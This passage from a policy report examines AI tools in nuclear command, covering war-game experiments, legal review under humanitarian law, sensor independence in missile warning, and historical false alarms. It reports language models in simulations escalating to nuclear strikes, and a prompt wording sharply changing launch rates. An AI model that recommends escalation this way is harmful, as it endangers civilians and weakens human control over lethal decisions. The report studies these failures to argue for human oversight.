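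That conclusion seems premature. The game did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that gave in to every demand would have scored very well while failing to deter. And if a short instruction can halve escalation, another can presumably raise it. In one of Touchent's tests, Claude Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of runs when an English prompt told it to reason in English, and in 37 per cent when the same prompt told it to reason in Japanese. Few staff officers would think of the working language as a strategic choice. Whoever writes the prompt is in effect helping to set policy, so commanders should be able to see the prompt.

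No state says that it lets such models decide on nuclear use. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of the decision. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) think that bringing AI into American nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" to other uses, including intelligence analysis and planning, for which the Pentagon has used AI in recent operations in Iran. States are therefore more likely to use a language model for advice than to let it decide. None of the nuclear experiments had a person review the model's recommendation before it was carried out, so they don't show how many bad options a commander would have stopped.

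Human players escalate too, and it is hard to say whether language models escalate more. Rivera and colleagues cite earlier research in which computer models escalated more than people did, but those programs long predate language models. Lamparth and colleagues used expert players but included no nuclear options, and the three 2026 experiments had no human players. Commanders don't need to settle this question, because they should reject a bad option whether a program or a planner proposed it.

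### Checks a commander could make

A commander cannot tell from these results which outputs will be bad, so each one needs checking. The four checks below are based on the failures in the experiments. There is little public evidence on how well they would work with real staffs.

The quickest way to check whether an AI-generated option fits the strategy is to compare it with written guidance. Before a crisis, the political leadership sets down what it wants to achieve and avoid, and which actions it rules out, including those the law forbids. A human planner then marks which aims each option serves and which limits it breaks. The planner should do this after the tool has produced its options, and not rely on putting the guidance into the prompt.

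When Lamparth and colleagues added the president's three priorities to the models' briefing, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o became less likely to hold fire. Protecting American service members ranked first and avoiding escalation last, so the models may simply have followed the ranking. A person comparing the models' choices with the guidance could at least ask whether the president intended this result, though such a comparison is better at catching contradictions than at revealing something the models failed to consider.

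Menus of options should be required to include waiting, because that option is especially likely to be missing. Daryl Kimball warns in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that commanders under pressure may receive algorithm-generated menus of options that neglect "creative, human-centered solutions". The option to wait should be as detailed as the strike options, including what the commander would probably know in ten minutes, which forces the country might lose by then, and which responses would still be possible.

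Including restraint in the list of options is not enough. The models in Payne's games could always return their forces to their starting positions, but did so in only 6.9 per cent of their actions. People should therefore write the option to wait, and the tool should not be able to remove it or rank it so low that users don't see it.

In an adversary's-eye reading, an officer who knows the other side well considers only what the adversary would see, not what the option is meant to achieve. The officer asks what the adversary's sensors would show, what the worst inference its leaders could reasonably draw would be, and what they could do to stop the attack. If nobody can answer the last question, the option leaves the adversary no way to stop the attack.

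The tool's own forecast of the adversary is not safe to rely on. In one of Payne's games, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay below the nuclear threshold because it had so often failed to carry out its threats. That same turn, GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of nuclear strikes, which an accident then turned into all-out war. Staff could also rerun the tool assuming that the adversary is frightened rather than aggressive. If the recommendation changes, it depends more on the assumption about the adversary's motive than on the evidence, and the commander should know this before choosing.

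The last check is a dissenting analysis by people who work from the original reports and have not seen how the tool ranked the options. Results so far are not encouraging for the easier alternative of asking a language model to disagree with itself. When Lamparth and colleagues had models simulate debates within a team, the discussions had a "farcical harmony". Whether the simulated players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what the team did.

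Newer models may well argue better, and Panda and Reddie see a role for them as assistants that help human players think through an adversary's responses. Asking a model the same question several times is also an easy way to expose an unstable recommendation. However, consistent answers don't show that a recommendation is sound. In tests by Jensen and colleagues, Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

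A dissent takes longer to prepare than the other checks, and an attack warning might leave no time for one. Planners could write dissents in peacetime for the options already in the president's library. An option that a tool first produced during a crisis would have no dissent, which is a good reason to treat it with more suspicion.

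## Keeping AI outputs consistent with law and humanitarian principles

A strike option from an AI tool can fit a government's strategy and still be unlawful. International humanitarian law governs how the parties to a war may fight, regardless of who started it, and three of its rules apply most directly to such an option.

Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives, and rules out weapons that attackers cannot direct at such targets. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected incidental harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. (Under a separate proportionality test in the law of self-defence, a state may use no more force overall than its defence needs.) Precaution requires constant care to spare civilians. Attackers must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose weapons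 and timing that reduce civilian harm, and call off an attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

Nuclear weapons make all three rules harder to follow. Blast and heat cover a wide area, and fallout drifts with the wind. Since nobody can recall a land-based missile, all checks on such a strike have to happen before launch.

### The 1996 advisory opinion

In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the Court's advisory opinion, does not bind states but carries a lot of weight. The judges found unanimously that no rule specifically authorises nuclear use, and by 11 votes to 3 that no treaty or custom comprehensively prohibits it. Legality therefore depends on the general rules of international law. Russia, Britain and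 the United States told the Court that the law of war covers nuclear weapons, and no state argued that states were free to ignore humanitarian limits.

States disagreed about whether nuclear weapons could ever be used lawfully. Britain argued that a low-yield weapon used against warships on the high seas, or troops in sparsely populated areas, might kill comparatively few civilians. Others replied that nobody can confine the effects of a nuclear explosion in space or time, so every use is indiscriminate. The Court accepted neither argument. It said that no state defending limited use had specified the circumstances that would justify it, or shown that it would not escalate to all-out use. It also called nuclear use "scarcely reconcilable" with humanitarian law, but did not think it had sufficient grounds to conclude that every use would break the law.

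The Court's central holding was that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would "generally" be contrary to the law of armed conflict, but that the Court could not decide whether such threat or use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with the survival of a state at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this holding, and the president's casting vote carried it.

In the tied vote, three of the seven judges who opposed the paragraph probably thought it too permissive, because they had also voted against the finding that no comprehensive prohibition exists. One of them, Mohamed Shahabuddeen, accepted the first part except for the word "generally". In the *Dissenting opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen* (1996), he argued that the Court could and should have answered the question one way or the other. The Court ruled on threatening or using nuclear weapons and declined to pronounce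 on the policy of deterrence, so the campaign group Reaching Critical Will simplifies in *International Court of Justice and its 1996 advisory opinion* when it describes a ruling that the weapons are "generally illegal". The Court also said that if a use of weapons would break humanitarian law, threatening that use would break it too. A strike option can therefore raise a legal problem before anyone fires, if a government announces that it will carry the option out.

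The Court did not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful when a state's survival is at stake. This matters for AI because leaders would probably learn of such a threat from a warning system. A false report of forty incoming missiles would convince them that they were in that situation, and a lawyer who trusted the report could give careful advice based on an attack that was not happening.

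### Additional Protocol I and American policy

The fullest written version of these rules is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, India, Pakistan and Israel have not ratified it. Britain and France have, but both declared that the rules it introduced do not regulate nuclear weapons, and the United States made a similar statement when it signed. The Court saw no need to decide whether the Protocol applies to nuclear weapons. It noted that the conference that drafted the Protocol had not substantively debated them, and that customary rules bind every state whether or not a treaty restates them.

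The dispute is therefore about which rules were new in 1977. Distinction was certainly not new, and governments that reject the Protocol's application to nuclear weapons mostly accept proportionality and feasible precautions as customary law too. The disagreement is over rules such as the bans on severe environmental damage and on reprisals against civilians. A reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act meant to make an enemy stop its own violations, and a government might use that justification for striking a city after an enemy strike on a city. Engineers who build legal limits into a planning tool have to adopt one reading of the law, and commanders should know which one, especially if allies share the tool.

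American policy is clearer than American treaty commitments. The Pentagon's 2013 report on nuclear employment strategy stated that all nuclear plans must be consistent with the fundamental principles of the law of armed conflict, and that the United States would not intentionally target civilians. The Nuclear Posture Reviews of 2018 and 2022 also committed the country to that law. This policy rules out bombing a city to kill its inhabitants, but it does not specify how many of them planners may expect to kill when striking military targets, many of which are in or near cities. The plans are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how strictly planners apply the policy.

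### A strike near a city

Suppose an AI planning tool proposes a low-yield nuclear strike on bunkers that hold an adversary's nuclear missiles, 9 kilometres from a city of 300,000 people. It gives a 95 per cent chance of destroying the bunkers and expects 4,000 civilian deaths. A legal adviser has an hour to comment. (All the numbers are invented.)

The adviser first needs to know whether the missile launchers are still at the target. The tool identified them in a satellite image with a score of 0.92, but the image is 30 hours old, and the score applies only to what the image shows. If the launchers have left, the bunkers may still be a military objective, but destroying them would give a much smaller military advantage to weigh against civilian deaths when judging proportionality.

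The figure of 4,000 deaths is an average. The bunkers are deep, so the weapon has to explode at ground level, where it draws soil into the fireball and produces far more local fallout than an explosion high in the air. There is an 80 per cent chance that the wind will carry the fallout over farmland and kill 1,000 people, and a 20 per cent chance that it will carry it towards the city and kill 16,000. Neither outcome is close to 4,000, and the adviser can get a forecast in minutes that would show which is more likely.

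The tool's casualty estimate also depends on whom it counts. It may include deaths in the first two days but leave out later cancers, or patients who die because the hospitals have stopped working. Its population map may also be out of date. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate from states to promote humanitarian law, warns in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that training data can quickly lose their usefulness once a conflict begins. If 40,000 people have fled the city and are camping downwind, a map based on the last census will show no one there. Fallout might also cross into a neutral country. The Court held that the law of neutrality applies whatever weapons the parties use, but it did not settle exactly what that law requires.

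The alternative, conventional missiles, would have a 70 per cent chance of sealing the bunkers and would kill about 50 civilians. The nuclear option would raise the chance of success to 95 per cent but add 3,950 expected deaths, or 158 for each percentage point gained. Precaution favours the less harmful option when two options offer a similar advantage, but someone has to decide whether these two chances of success are similar enough for that rule to apply.

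That may depend on what the adversary intends. If the missiles survived and the adversary fired them, a million people might die. The extra 25 percentage points would save 250,000 lives on average if the adversary was certain to fire, but only 2,500 if the chance of firing was 1 in 100, which is fewer than the strike would kill. Lives saved are only one measure of military advantage, but the example shows how much can depend on an estimate of intent, and a tool's assumptions about intent are the hardest to check.

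Retaliation could add more expected deaths than anything else. A 10 per cent chance that the strike provokes an attack killing a million people adds 100,000 expected deaths, 25 times the tool's figure. Lawyers usually count only the harm that an attack itself causes, so these deaths might fall outside the proportionality test. But the Court treated the risk of escalation as a reason to doubt the case for limited use, and a commander should want to see the number even if the test excludes it.

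| What the adviser must know | What software can estimate | What a person must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Target status | Whether new images still show launchers | Whether the site is a military objective, and what destroying it would gain |
| Civilian deaths | A range for each scenario | Which deaths count, and whether they are excessive |
| Fallout | Its probable path and dose, given the weather | How much risk to impose on the city or a neutral country |
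| Alternatives | Chance of success and likely deaths for each | Whether a less harmful option is good enough |
| Uncertainty | How far the results change with the inputs | Whether to act on this evidence or wait for more |

Software could do nearly everything in the middle column better than a lawyer who has only an hour. The ICRC notes that some armed forces already use computers to estimate civilian casualties in conventional strikes, and that commanders treat the result as one source of information. It holds that a human must decide whether a target is a military objective and whether an attack is lawful. One reason is that the law does not specify how many civilian deaths are "excessive" for a given military advantage. A tool that labels an option "proportionate" therefore applies a threshold its designers chose, probably years earlier and without considering the city being targeted.

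On these facts the adviser should object to the strike, because the image is old, the wind is easy to check, and there is a conventional alternative. If the leader orders the strike anyway, the officers below face the separate problem of when to refuse an unlawful order.

### Legal review of decision-support software

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. The United States is not a party to the Protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy. A planning tool is not clearly a weapon, means or method of warfare, because it only provides advice.

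The ICRC thinks the duty to review extends to decision-support systems that are part of a weapon system, or part of the process by which people will use one. It asks states to consider reviewing other software involved in decisions to use force, at least as good practice. Reviewers should look at how users behave, including their tendency to trust the machine too much, and should repeat the review whenever a change to the system alters its function or effects.

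By that standard, the tool in the example needs a review because it recommends which weapon to use and where. A warning filter is a harder case because it affects whether a leader uses nuclear weapons but has little to do with how. A language model that summarises intelligence for many purposes would probably not need a review, even if its summaries are used in a nuclear assessment. These gaps are a good argument for the ICRC's broader recommendation. Repeated reviews might be impractical for a commercial model that its developer updates every few weeks, unless the armed forces freeze one version.

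A nuclear-armed state that reads the Protocol's new rules as not applying to nuclear weapons could also claim exemption from the review by arguing that Article 36 is one of those rules. It could still do the review voluntarily, and if its policy is that its nuclear plans are lawful, it has an obvious reason to review software that helps to write them.

Reviewers can check before deployment whether the tool uses current population data, shows a range of outcomes and lets users challenge its results, although they cannot clear a particular strike at that stage. Without this review, the adviser would have to find these things out within the hour.

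### Who answers for a wrong output

Software has no legal duties; the ICRC puts the obligation on the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack, and they remain accountable for judging whether it is lawful. In talks on autonomous weapons, governments accepted by consensus that humans must keep responsibility because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", as Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook.

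Participants in UN talks on autonomous weapons disagree about whether the law already requires human control. According to Bruun and colleagues, Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC argued that it does so implicitly, while the United States replied that control and judgment are useful guides to compliance but not legal requirements. The talks were about weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, so they apply only loosely to a tool that gives advice. They ended in November 2026 with the question unresolved, an agreement to hold more talks and no firm commitment, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

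Keeping responsibility with humans does not guarantee that a particular human is to blame. Under the rules, the lawfulness of an attack depends on what the attacker expected, given the information reasonably available at the time. Suppose the commander in the example approves the strike, and the fallout kills thousands of people in the camp that the tool's map left out. If a drone had photographed the camp that morning and nobody asked for the pictures, the commander would be hard to defend. The ICRC describes someone who attacks based solely on an AI output as a "human rubber stamp" who has not assessed whether the attack is lawful.

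If nobody had such pictures, relying on the map may have been reasonable, and the attack may not have broken the law for that reason. A war crime generally requires intent and knowledge. The Rome Statute, which established the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to launch an attack knowing that the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive. Someone who honestly believes a wrong number does not have that knowledge. (Britain and France are the only nuclear-armed states that have joined the court, and France declared that the statute's war-crimes article covers only conventional weapons.) The state is responsible for unlawful acts by its armed forces even when no individual has committed a crime.

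The people who supplied and approved the tool may be at fault if they knew the map was old and said nothing, though proving criminal intent would be difficult. The ICRC wants developers to record the limits of their testing and share this information with users. This would help satisfy the tracing condition for meaningful human control, because a commander who had received a written warning about the map could not later plead ignorance, and a developer who had withheld one would be easier to identify. The records are useful mainly for influencing what people do before a nuclear war, since the threat of prosecution afterwards is weak when the courts may not survive.

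### The humanitarian objection

The ICRC's advice on designing decision-support tools concerns conventional war. In that advice, the ICRC says such tools "must never be incorporated into nuclear-weapon command-and-control systems". It has also long said it is extremely doubtful that anyone could use nuclear weapons in accordance with humanitarian law.

If no use can be lawful, the legal adviser in the example can correctly give only one answer, that the strike is unlawful. Fresher images and a better wind forecast would make the tool's output more accurate, but the strike would still be unlawful because the weapon kills indiscriminately and no hospital system could help the survivors. Human oversight can likewise correct an estimate of deaths without making those deaths acceptable. It may even do harm, because a leader may order a strike more readily if a lawyer has approved it, and a government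 that advertises human control can present its arsenal as responsibly managed, which reduces the pressure on it to disarm. The 1996 opinion gives the objectors some support, since the judges found unanimously that states are obliged to negotiate nuclear disarmament and bring those negotiations to a conclusion.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, makes this view law for its 75 parties. Their first review conference ended on 4 December 2026 with a declaration against "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts", according to Jiji Press in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had told delegates that eliminating nuclear weapons entirely is the only guarantee against their use, allAfrica's *Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer* (2026) reports.

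Yet the same conference called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, according to an Associated Press report in the Daily Sitka Sentinel, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). The report also describes the parties' warning about the risks of AI in nuclear command and early warning, a subject the General Assembly had taken up in resolution 80/23. So the states most committed to abolition treat human oversight as compatible with that goal, at least while the weapons exist.

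All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. The 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which five of them and nearly all other countries have joined, failed to address AI and nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026). The best statement of the nuclear-armed states' legal reply is therefore still what Britain and the United States told the Court in 1995, that legality depends on the circumstances and that some uses would kill few civilians. This argument is plausible for a strike on a warship in the middle of an ocean, but it offers little support for striking a target 9 kilometres from a city. Their other argument is that deterrence prevents war and needs plans a government could carry out. Even if deterrence works, that would be a reason to keep the weapons and would not make any particular strike lawful.

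Others share the goal of abolition and want to lower the risk in the meantime. The Arms Control Association, which works for a world without nuclear weapons, argued in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) that human control would reduce the danger. Whether this approach is right depends largely on how much oversight delays disarmament. Suppose the chance of a mistaken launch is 1 in 1,000 each year and disarmament is 30 years away. The total risk is about 3 per cent, and oversight that halves the yearly chance lowers it to about 1.5 per cent. If the appearance of control also delayed disarmament, the delay would have to last another 30 years to cancel the gain. A delay that long seems unlikely, because states have many other reasons to keep their weapons, but there is little evidence either way.

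The objection is also stronger against approving strikes than against rejecting them. If every nuclear strike is unlawful, an officer who rejects a false warning or blocks a bad option has prevented a crime, and oversight goes wrong only when it allows a strike. A legal adviser could therefore have the power to object to an option or delay it, without ever certifying one as lawful. Governments that say their nuclear plans comply with the law would probably resist such a rule, because it would cast doubt on all of those plans.

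## Checking an AI warning against independent evidence

To find out whether an attack warning is true, a commander needs evidence that did not pass through the system that raised it. Running that system again on the same data would normally repeat any mistake, and its confidence score comes from the same calculation as the warning, so neither is an independent check. A language model's summary of the system's output adds no new evidence.

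### Heat and radar echoes

American warning practice gets independent evidence from sensors that detect different physical signs of an attack. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor and, minutes later, radars detect the missile itself. The rule that both should confirm an attack is called dual phenomenology. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators who investigated false alarms, describes it as a "fundamental and critical design feature" of the system.

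Checking infrared satellite warnings against radar works because the two kinds of sensor usually fail for different reasons. Sunlight on a cloud can look like exhaust to an infrared sensor, but it doesn't produce the radar track of a climbing missile. In October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon reported a missile launch after detecting an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit, but the rocket body had no burning motor for a satellite to detect. STRATCOM also wants two satellites to view a plume from different angles, which it calls stereo coverage. This improves the estimate of position and may rule out some reflections, but both satellites still rely on infrared.

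*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Peter Hayes, 2026) examines a partly declassified STRATCOM instruction from 2011. The instruction states that operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports, but that the potential for them "can never be eliminated". A less sensitive detector gives fewer false alarms but misses more launches.

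Dual phenomenology also has gaps. The satellite check is weak against cruise missiles and bombers because they give off much less heat than ballistic missiles. Two working sensors can also detect a real missile and cause an alarm when there is no attack. In March 1980, Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands as training, causing an alarm because the early track of one seemed to point towards the United States.

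### What a second alert is worth

The numbers in this calculation are illustrative. Suppose the chance that an attack begins in any hour is 1 in 1,000,000, or about one attack every 114 years. A satellite system raises an alert in 99 per cent of attacks. It also raises a false alert in 1 of every 10,000 hours without an attack, or about once every 14 months.

Bayes' rule gives the chance of an attack once an alert has arrived:

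*P(attack | alert) = P(alert | attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(alert)*

The vertical bar means "given", and *P(alert)* is the sum of the two ways an alert can happen:

- real attack and alert: 0.99 × 0.000001 = 0.00000099
- no attack and alert: 0.0001 × 0.999999 ≈ 0.0001
- chance of a real attack: 0.00000099 ÷ (0.00000099 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.0098, or about 1 per cent

Over 114 years, the system would detect roughly one attack and give about 100 false alarms. So even if a detector sounds almost perfect, its alerts are about 99 per cent likely to be false.

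Now suppose that a radar system with the same rates also raises an alert, and that its errors have nothing to do with the satellites' errors. The result of the first step becomes the starting point for the second:

- real attack and second alert: 0.99 × 0.0098 ≈ 0.0097
- no attack and second alert: 0.0001 × 0.9902 ≈ 0.0001
- chance of a real attack: 0.0097 ÷ (0.0097 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.99, or about 99 per cent

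If the radar system instead repeats the satellite system's false alarms half the time, only the second line changes:

- no attack and second alert: 0.5 × 0.9902 ≈ 0.495
- chance of a real attack: 0.0097 ÷ (0.0097 + 0.495) ≈ 0.019, or about 2 per cent

The commander sees the same two alerts in both situations. To tell the situations apart, someone has to measure how often the two systems are wrong at the same time. Testing each system separately would not reveal the difference, because the radar system could still have an overall false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000.

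| What the second system reports | Chance of a real attack |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet, because no missile could be in view | 1% |
| An alert, with independent errors | 99% |
| An alert, but it repeats 1 in 100 of the first system's false alarms | 49% |
| An alert, but it repeats half of them | 2% |
| No alert, though a missile should be in view | 0.01% |

A link between the systems that shows up in only 1 false alarm in 100 is enough to reduce near-certainty to about even odds. The last row shows why it is so valuable when sensors detect nothing. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) argues that the most important function of America's warning satellites so far has been to assure policymakers that nobody had launched missiles.

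The result also depends on the starting estimate. If the chance of an attack in a given hour of a severe crisis were 1 in 1,000, a single alert would raise it to about 91 per cent. No data can establish the right starting estimate, so the rule is better for comparing kinds of evidence than for advising a president on how likely an attack is.

### How two systems come to share an error

Two warning systems that use different physics can still make the same mistake if their training data came from the same source. Suppose one model classifies infrared signals and another classifies radar tracks. Nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack, so developers train both models on simulated attacks. If the same simulator produced both sets of data, and its designers never included a scientific rocket launched from an unexpected place, both models might label such a rocket as an attack.

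Fusion software can create a more direct link. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, describe Chinese research on using machine learning to combine satellite and radar measurements into a single assessment. That assessment could hide the fact that the radar had detected nothing, as in the invented case of the forty incoming missiles. China has satellites and radars that could confirm each other, but Richter and Tom think it probably lacks dual phenomenology safeguards. Their evidence is mostly published technical papers, which are a better guide to engineers' interests than to what officers must do before reporting an attack. They acknowledge that they can't be highly confident because China's system is secret.

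A cyber intrusion could affect both systems at once if it reached a point that all the data pass through. Peter Hayes notes that the same American satellites and ground stations serve both strategic warning and a separate system for warning forces overseas, so one breach could damage both. (The overseas system deliberately accepts more false reports in exchange for speed.) An intruder is also worse than a random fault, because an intruder who wants to be believed will make the false tracks match. If the second system repeats every false alarm of the first, its alert leaves the chance of an attack at about 1 per cent.

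People can also make warning systems less independent of each other. A radar operator who knows about a satellite alert may trust it and so read an ambiguous echo as a missile.

### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. The data came from a test scenario that had somehow entered the live warning display. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the episode to President Carter in a memo reproduced in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). Some sensors also fed data directly to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Officers there noticed within a minute that something was wrong. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. By Brown's account, a conference judged the warning false in under six minutes,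 although the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes.

The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) adds that ten fighters took off, and that the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Brown told Carter that new rules on connecting the test computer had made a repeat impossible. Four months later NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators could not reproduce the failure and did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

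At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. SAC's duty controller still sent the alert crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared and then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

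According to Hart and Goldwater, every command post concluded within minutes that the data were false because the sensors had detected nothing, the reported attack followed no logical sequence, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. The cause was a faulty 46-cent chip in equipment that prepared NORAD's outgoing messages. To test the lines, NORAD constantly sent messages with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD had no display of what it was sending. On 6 June, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault and reproduced the false attack, and SAC crews started their engines again.

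Afterwards, SAC changed its instructions so that, under most conditions, the duty officer had to compare data received directly from the sensors with NORAD's version before alerting the bombers. A commander needs roughly the same rule for an AI-fused warning, and it works only if the direct feed still exists. Even in 1980, SAC's direct feed was incomplete. It included satellite data, but data from the northern radars that tracked land-based missiles reached SAC only through NORAD.

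On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. The officer in charge, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives his main reason as the small number of missiles, since he expected a real attack to be massive. He also distrusted the new satellites, and nothing appeared on ground radar, which would have detected missiles minutes after the satellites did. Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* reports that investigators traced the alarm to the satellite Cosmos 1382. The usual explanation is that the satellite had detected sunlight reflected from clouds.

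An empty radar screen was very weak evidence for Petrov until the missiles could have risen above the radar horizon. His independent evidence was his belief that the United States would start a war with more missiles than the warning showed, and its reliability depended on that belief. If only 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with so few missiles, the small number would lower the chance of an attack from 1 per cent to about 0.01 per cent, the same reduction as for an empty radar screen in the table.

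An officer's beliefs about how an attack would begin can also make a false alarm more credible. On 25 January 1995, Russian radars detected a rocket off Norway whose path looked like the start of an American attack, according to the Arms Control Association. It was a Black Brant XII, a scientific research rocket. Slides by Postol (2022) show that a single missile might have worried Russian officers because a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere could blind their warning radars before a larger strike. An officer who feared a blinding attack would expect to see just one missile, so he would have less reason than Petrov to take a small number as a sign of error.

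The public record for 1995 is much thinner than for the American cases. By the usual account, Norway had given notice of the launch but the notice did not reach the radar crews, President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated, and the alarm ended after some minutes of tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Russia also had warning satellites, described in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002), so its officers could in principle have checked for launches from the United States. The radars had correctly detected a real rocket, which may be why Podvig (2025) calls 1983 a "false alarm" and 1995 an "event". A second sensor confirming the rocket would have made the misunderstanding worse. The officers needed information about the rocket's purpose and destination.

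### What the survived alarms prove

Brown concluded from the 1979 alarm that the system places human judgment "in a position to override computer mistakes". Hart and Goldwater denied that the alarms of June 1980 had brought the country close to nuclear war. GAO, the congressional audit office, later testified that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These views are compatible, since a broken chip did lead bomber crews to start their engines, but starting engines is far short of launching a missile.

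Four correct judgments in four alarms are weak evidence of reliability. Officers with only an 80 per cent chance of rejecting each false alarm would still get all four right 41 per cent of the time. The record is also subject to a selection effect, because an error that led to all-out nuclear war might have left few survivors and no archive. Historians would therefore find a perfect record however unreliable the officers were.

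This argument has limits, because many failures would have stopped short of destroying the archives, such as an unauthorised launch order that someone cancelled. If such failures were common, some would probably have come to light. Hart and Goldwater also count 147 conferences held between January 1979 and June 1980 to evaluate possible threats to North America. Only four alarms in that period led to a threat assessment conference, and none led to the missile attack conference that would bring in the president. So officers were good at dismissing ordinary anomalies, although many of these were easy to dismiss. A June 1980 Pentagon background paper, published by the National Security Archive, mentions 50 to 60 Soviet test launches a year, most of them on tracks that plainly posed no threat.

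Secrecy also distorts the record. The public did not learn of a smaller false alarm on 28 May 1980 until 2012. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* has since added records of a supposed launch from a submarine off Oregon, which was probably the Mount Hebo alarm. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the Archive summarises, argues that the same errors could have been far more dangerous during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. Reporters in 1980 also raised the possibility that Soviet officers would detect the American alert and respond with one of their own. A false alarm can thus produce real evidence, because the bombers really are preparing to take off.

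In 1979 and 1980, officers caught the error quickly because they had sensor data that had not passed through the faulty part of the system. The 1980 error was also easier to spot because the attack it showed was implausible and differed between command posts. A model that learned to smooth out gaps and conflicts between sensors might have shown every command post the same plausible attack, leaving the independent sensor data as the officers' only reason for doubt.

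Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers could have recognised a real attack if stray data had come first, and the question is still hard to answer. The search for the fault caused some confusion even after everyone knew the data were false. An adversary who could plant false alerts might therefore use them to make officers dismiss a true one.

### When AI would make warnings more reliable

There is a good case for using AI to cross-check sensors. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force in 2024 to remove false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Agahi also suggests comparing a suspicious heat signal with the signatures of known missiles, and looking for odd patterns in a sensor's readings that indicate a fault. Saltini and colleagues expect that using AI to combine sensor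 data will reduce false alarms and confirm real threats faster.

Such tools might have helped in some of the historical cases. A model trained on reflections could perhaps have recognised the one in 1983 if its training data had included sunlight at that angle. In 1995, software could have matched the rocket to Norway's notice if someone had entered the notice. Simpler tools could address the 1980 fault, and NORAD's remedies included a program that compared outgoing messages with the data used to create them, and a display of what NORAD was sending.

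Better accuracy does not, however, make up for lost independence. Suppose AI cuts the satellite system's false-alarm rate to a tenth of what it was, but the new fusion software makes the radar system repeat half of the remaining false alarms. If both systems then gave an alert, the chance of a real attack would be about 16 per cent, compared with 99 per cent for the older, separate systems. Even if AI cut the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, the chance would be only about 66 per cent.

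AI would therefore improve warning most reliably if each kind of sensor kept its own software, trained on separate data, and reported its own result before any fusion. Richter and Tom would treat these separate assessments, and evidence that fused results play only a supporting role, as signs that a state takes dual phenomenology seriously. Commanders should be able to see each sensor's result, including when a working radar has detected nothing, and at least one result should reach them without passing through the fusion software. The AI could flag an alert as a probable sensor fault but should not be able to delete it.

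Testers would also have to measure how often the two systems make the same errors. To show with reasonable confidence that the radar system repeats fewer than 1 in 100 of the satellite system's false alarms, they would need to see about 300 of those alarms with no repeats. At one false alarm every 14 months, that would take more than 340 years, so they would have to create the alarms artificially, using rockets, reflections and faults that neither model's developers had seen. The result would still cover only the kinds of error the testers had thought to include.

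Waiting for a second sensor also takes time and misses some attacks. With the illustrative rates, two independent systems would both detect about 98 per cent of attacks, compared with 99 per cent for one. A government that fears losing its forces or its leaders within minutes may not accept this trade-off, even though it seems worthwhile for removing nearly all false alarms.

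## Why commanders accept wrong machine advice or reject right advice

Independent evidence protects a commander only if the commander gives it proper weight. An officer might believe a high-confidence AI warning even when the radar screen is empty. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants, while algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than the alternative.

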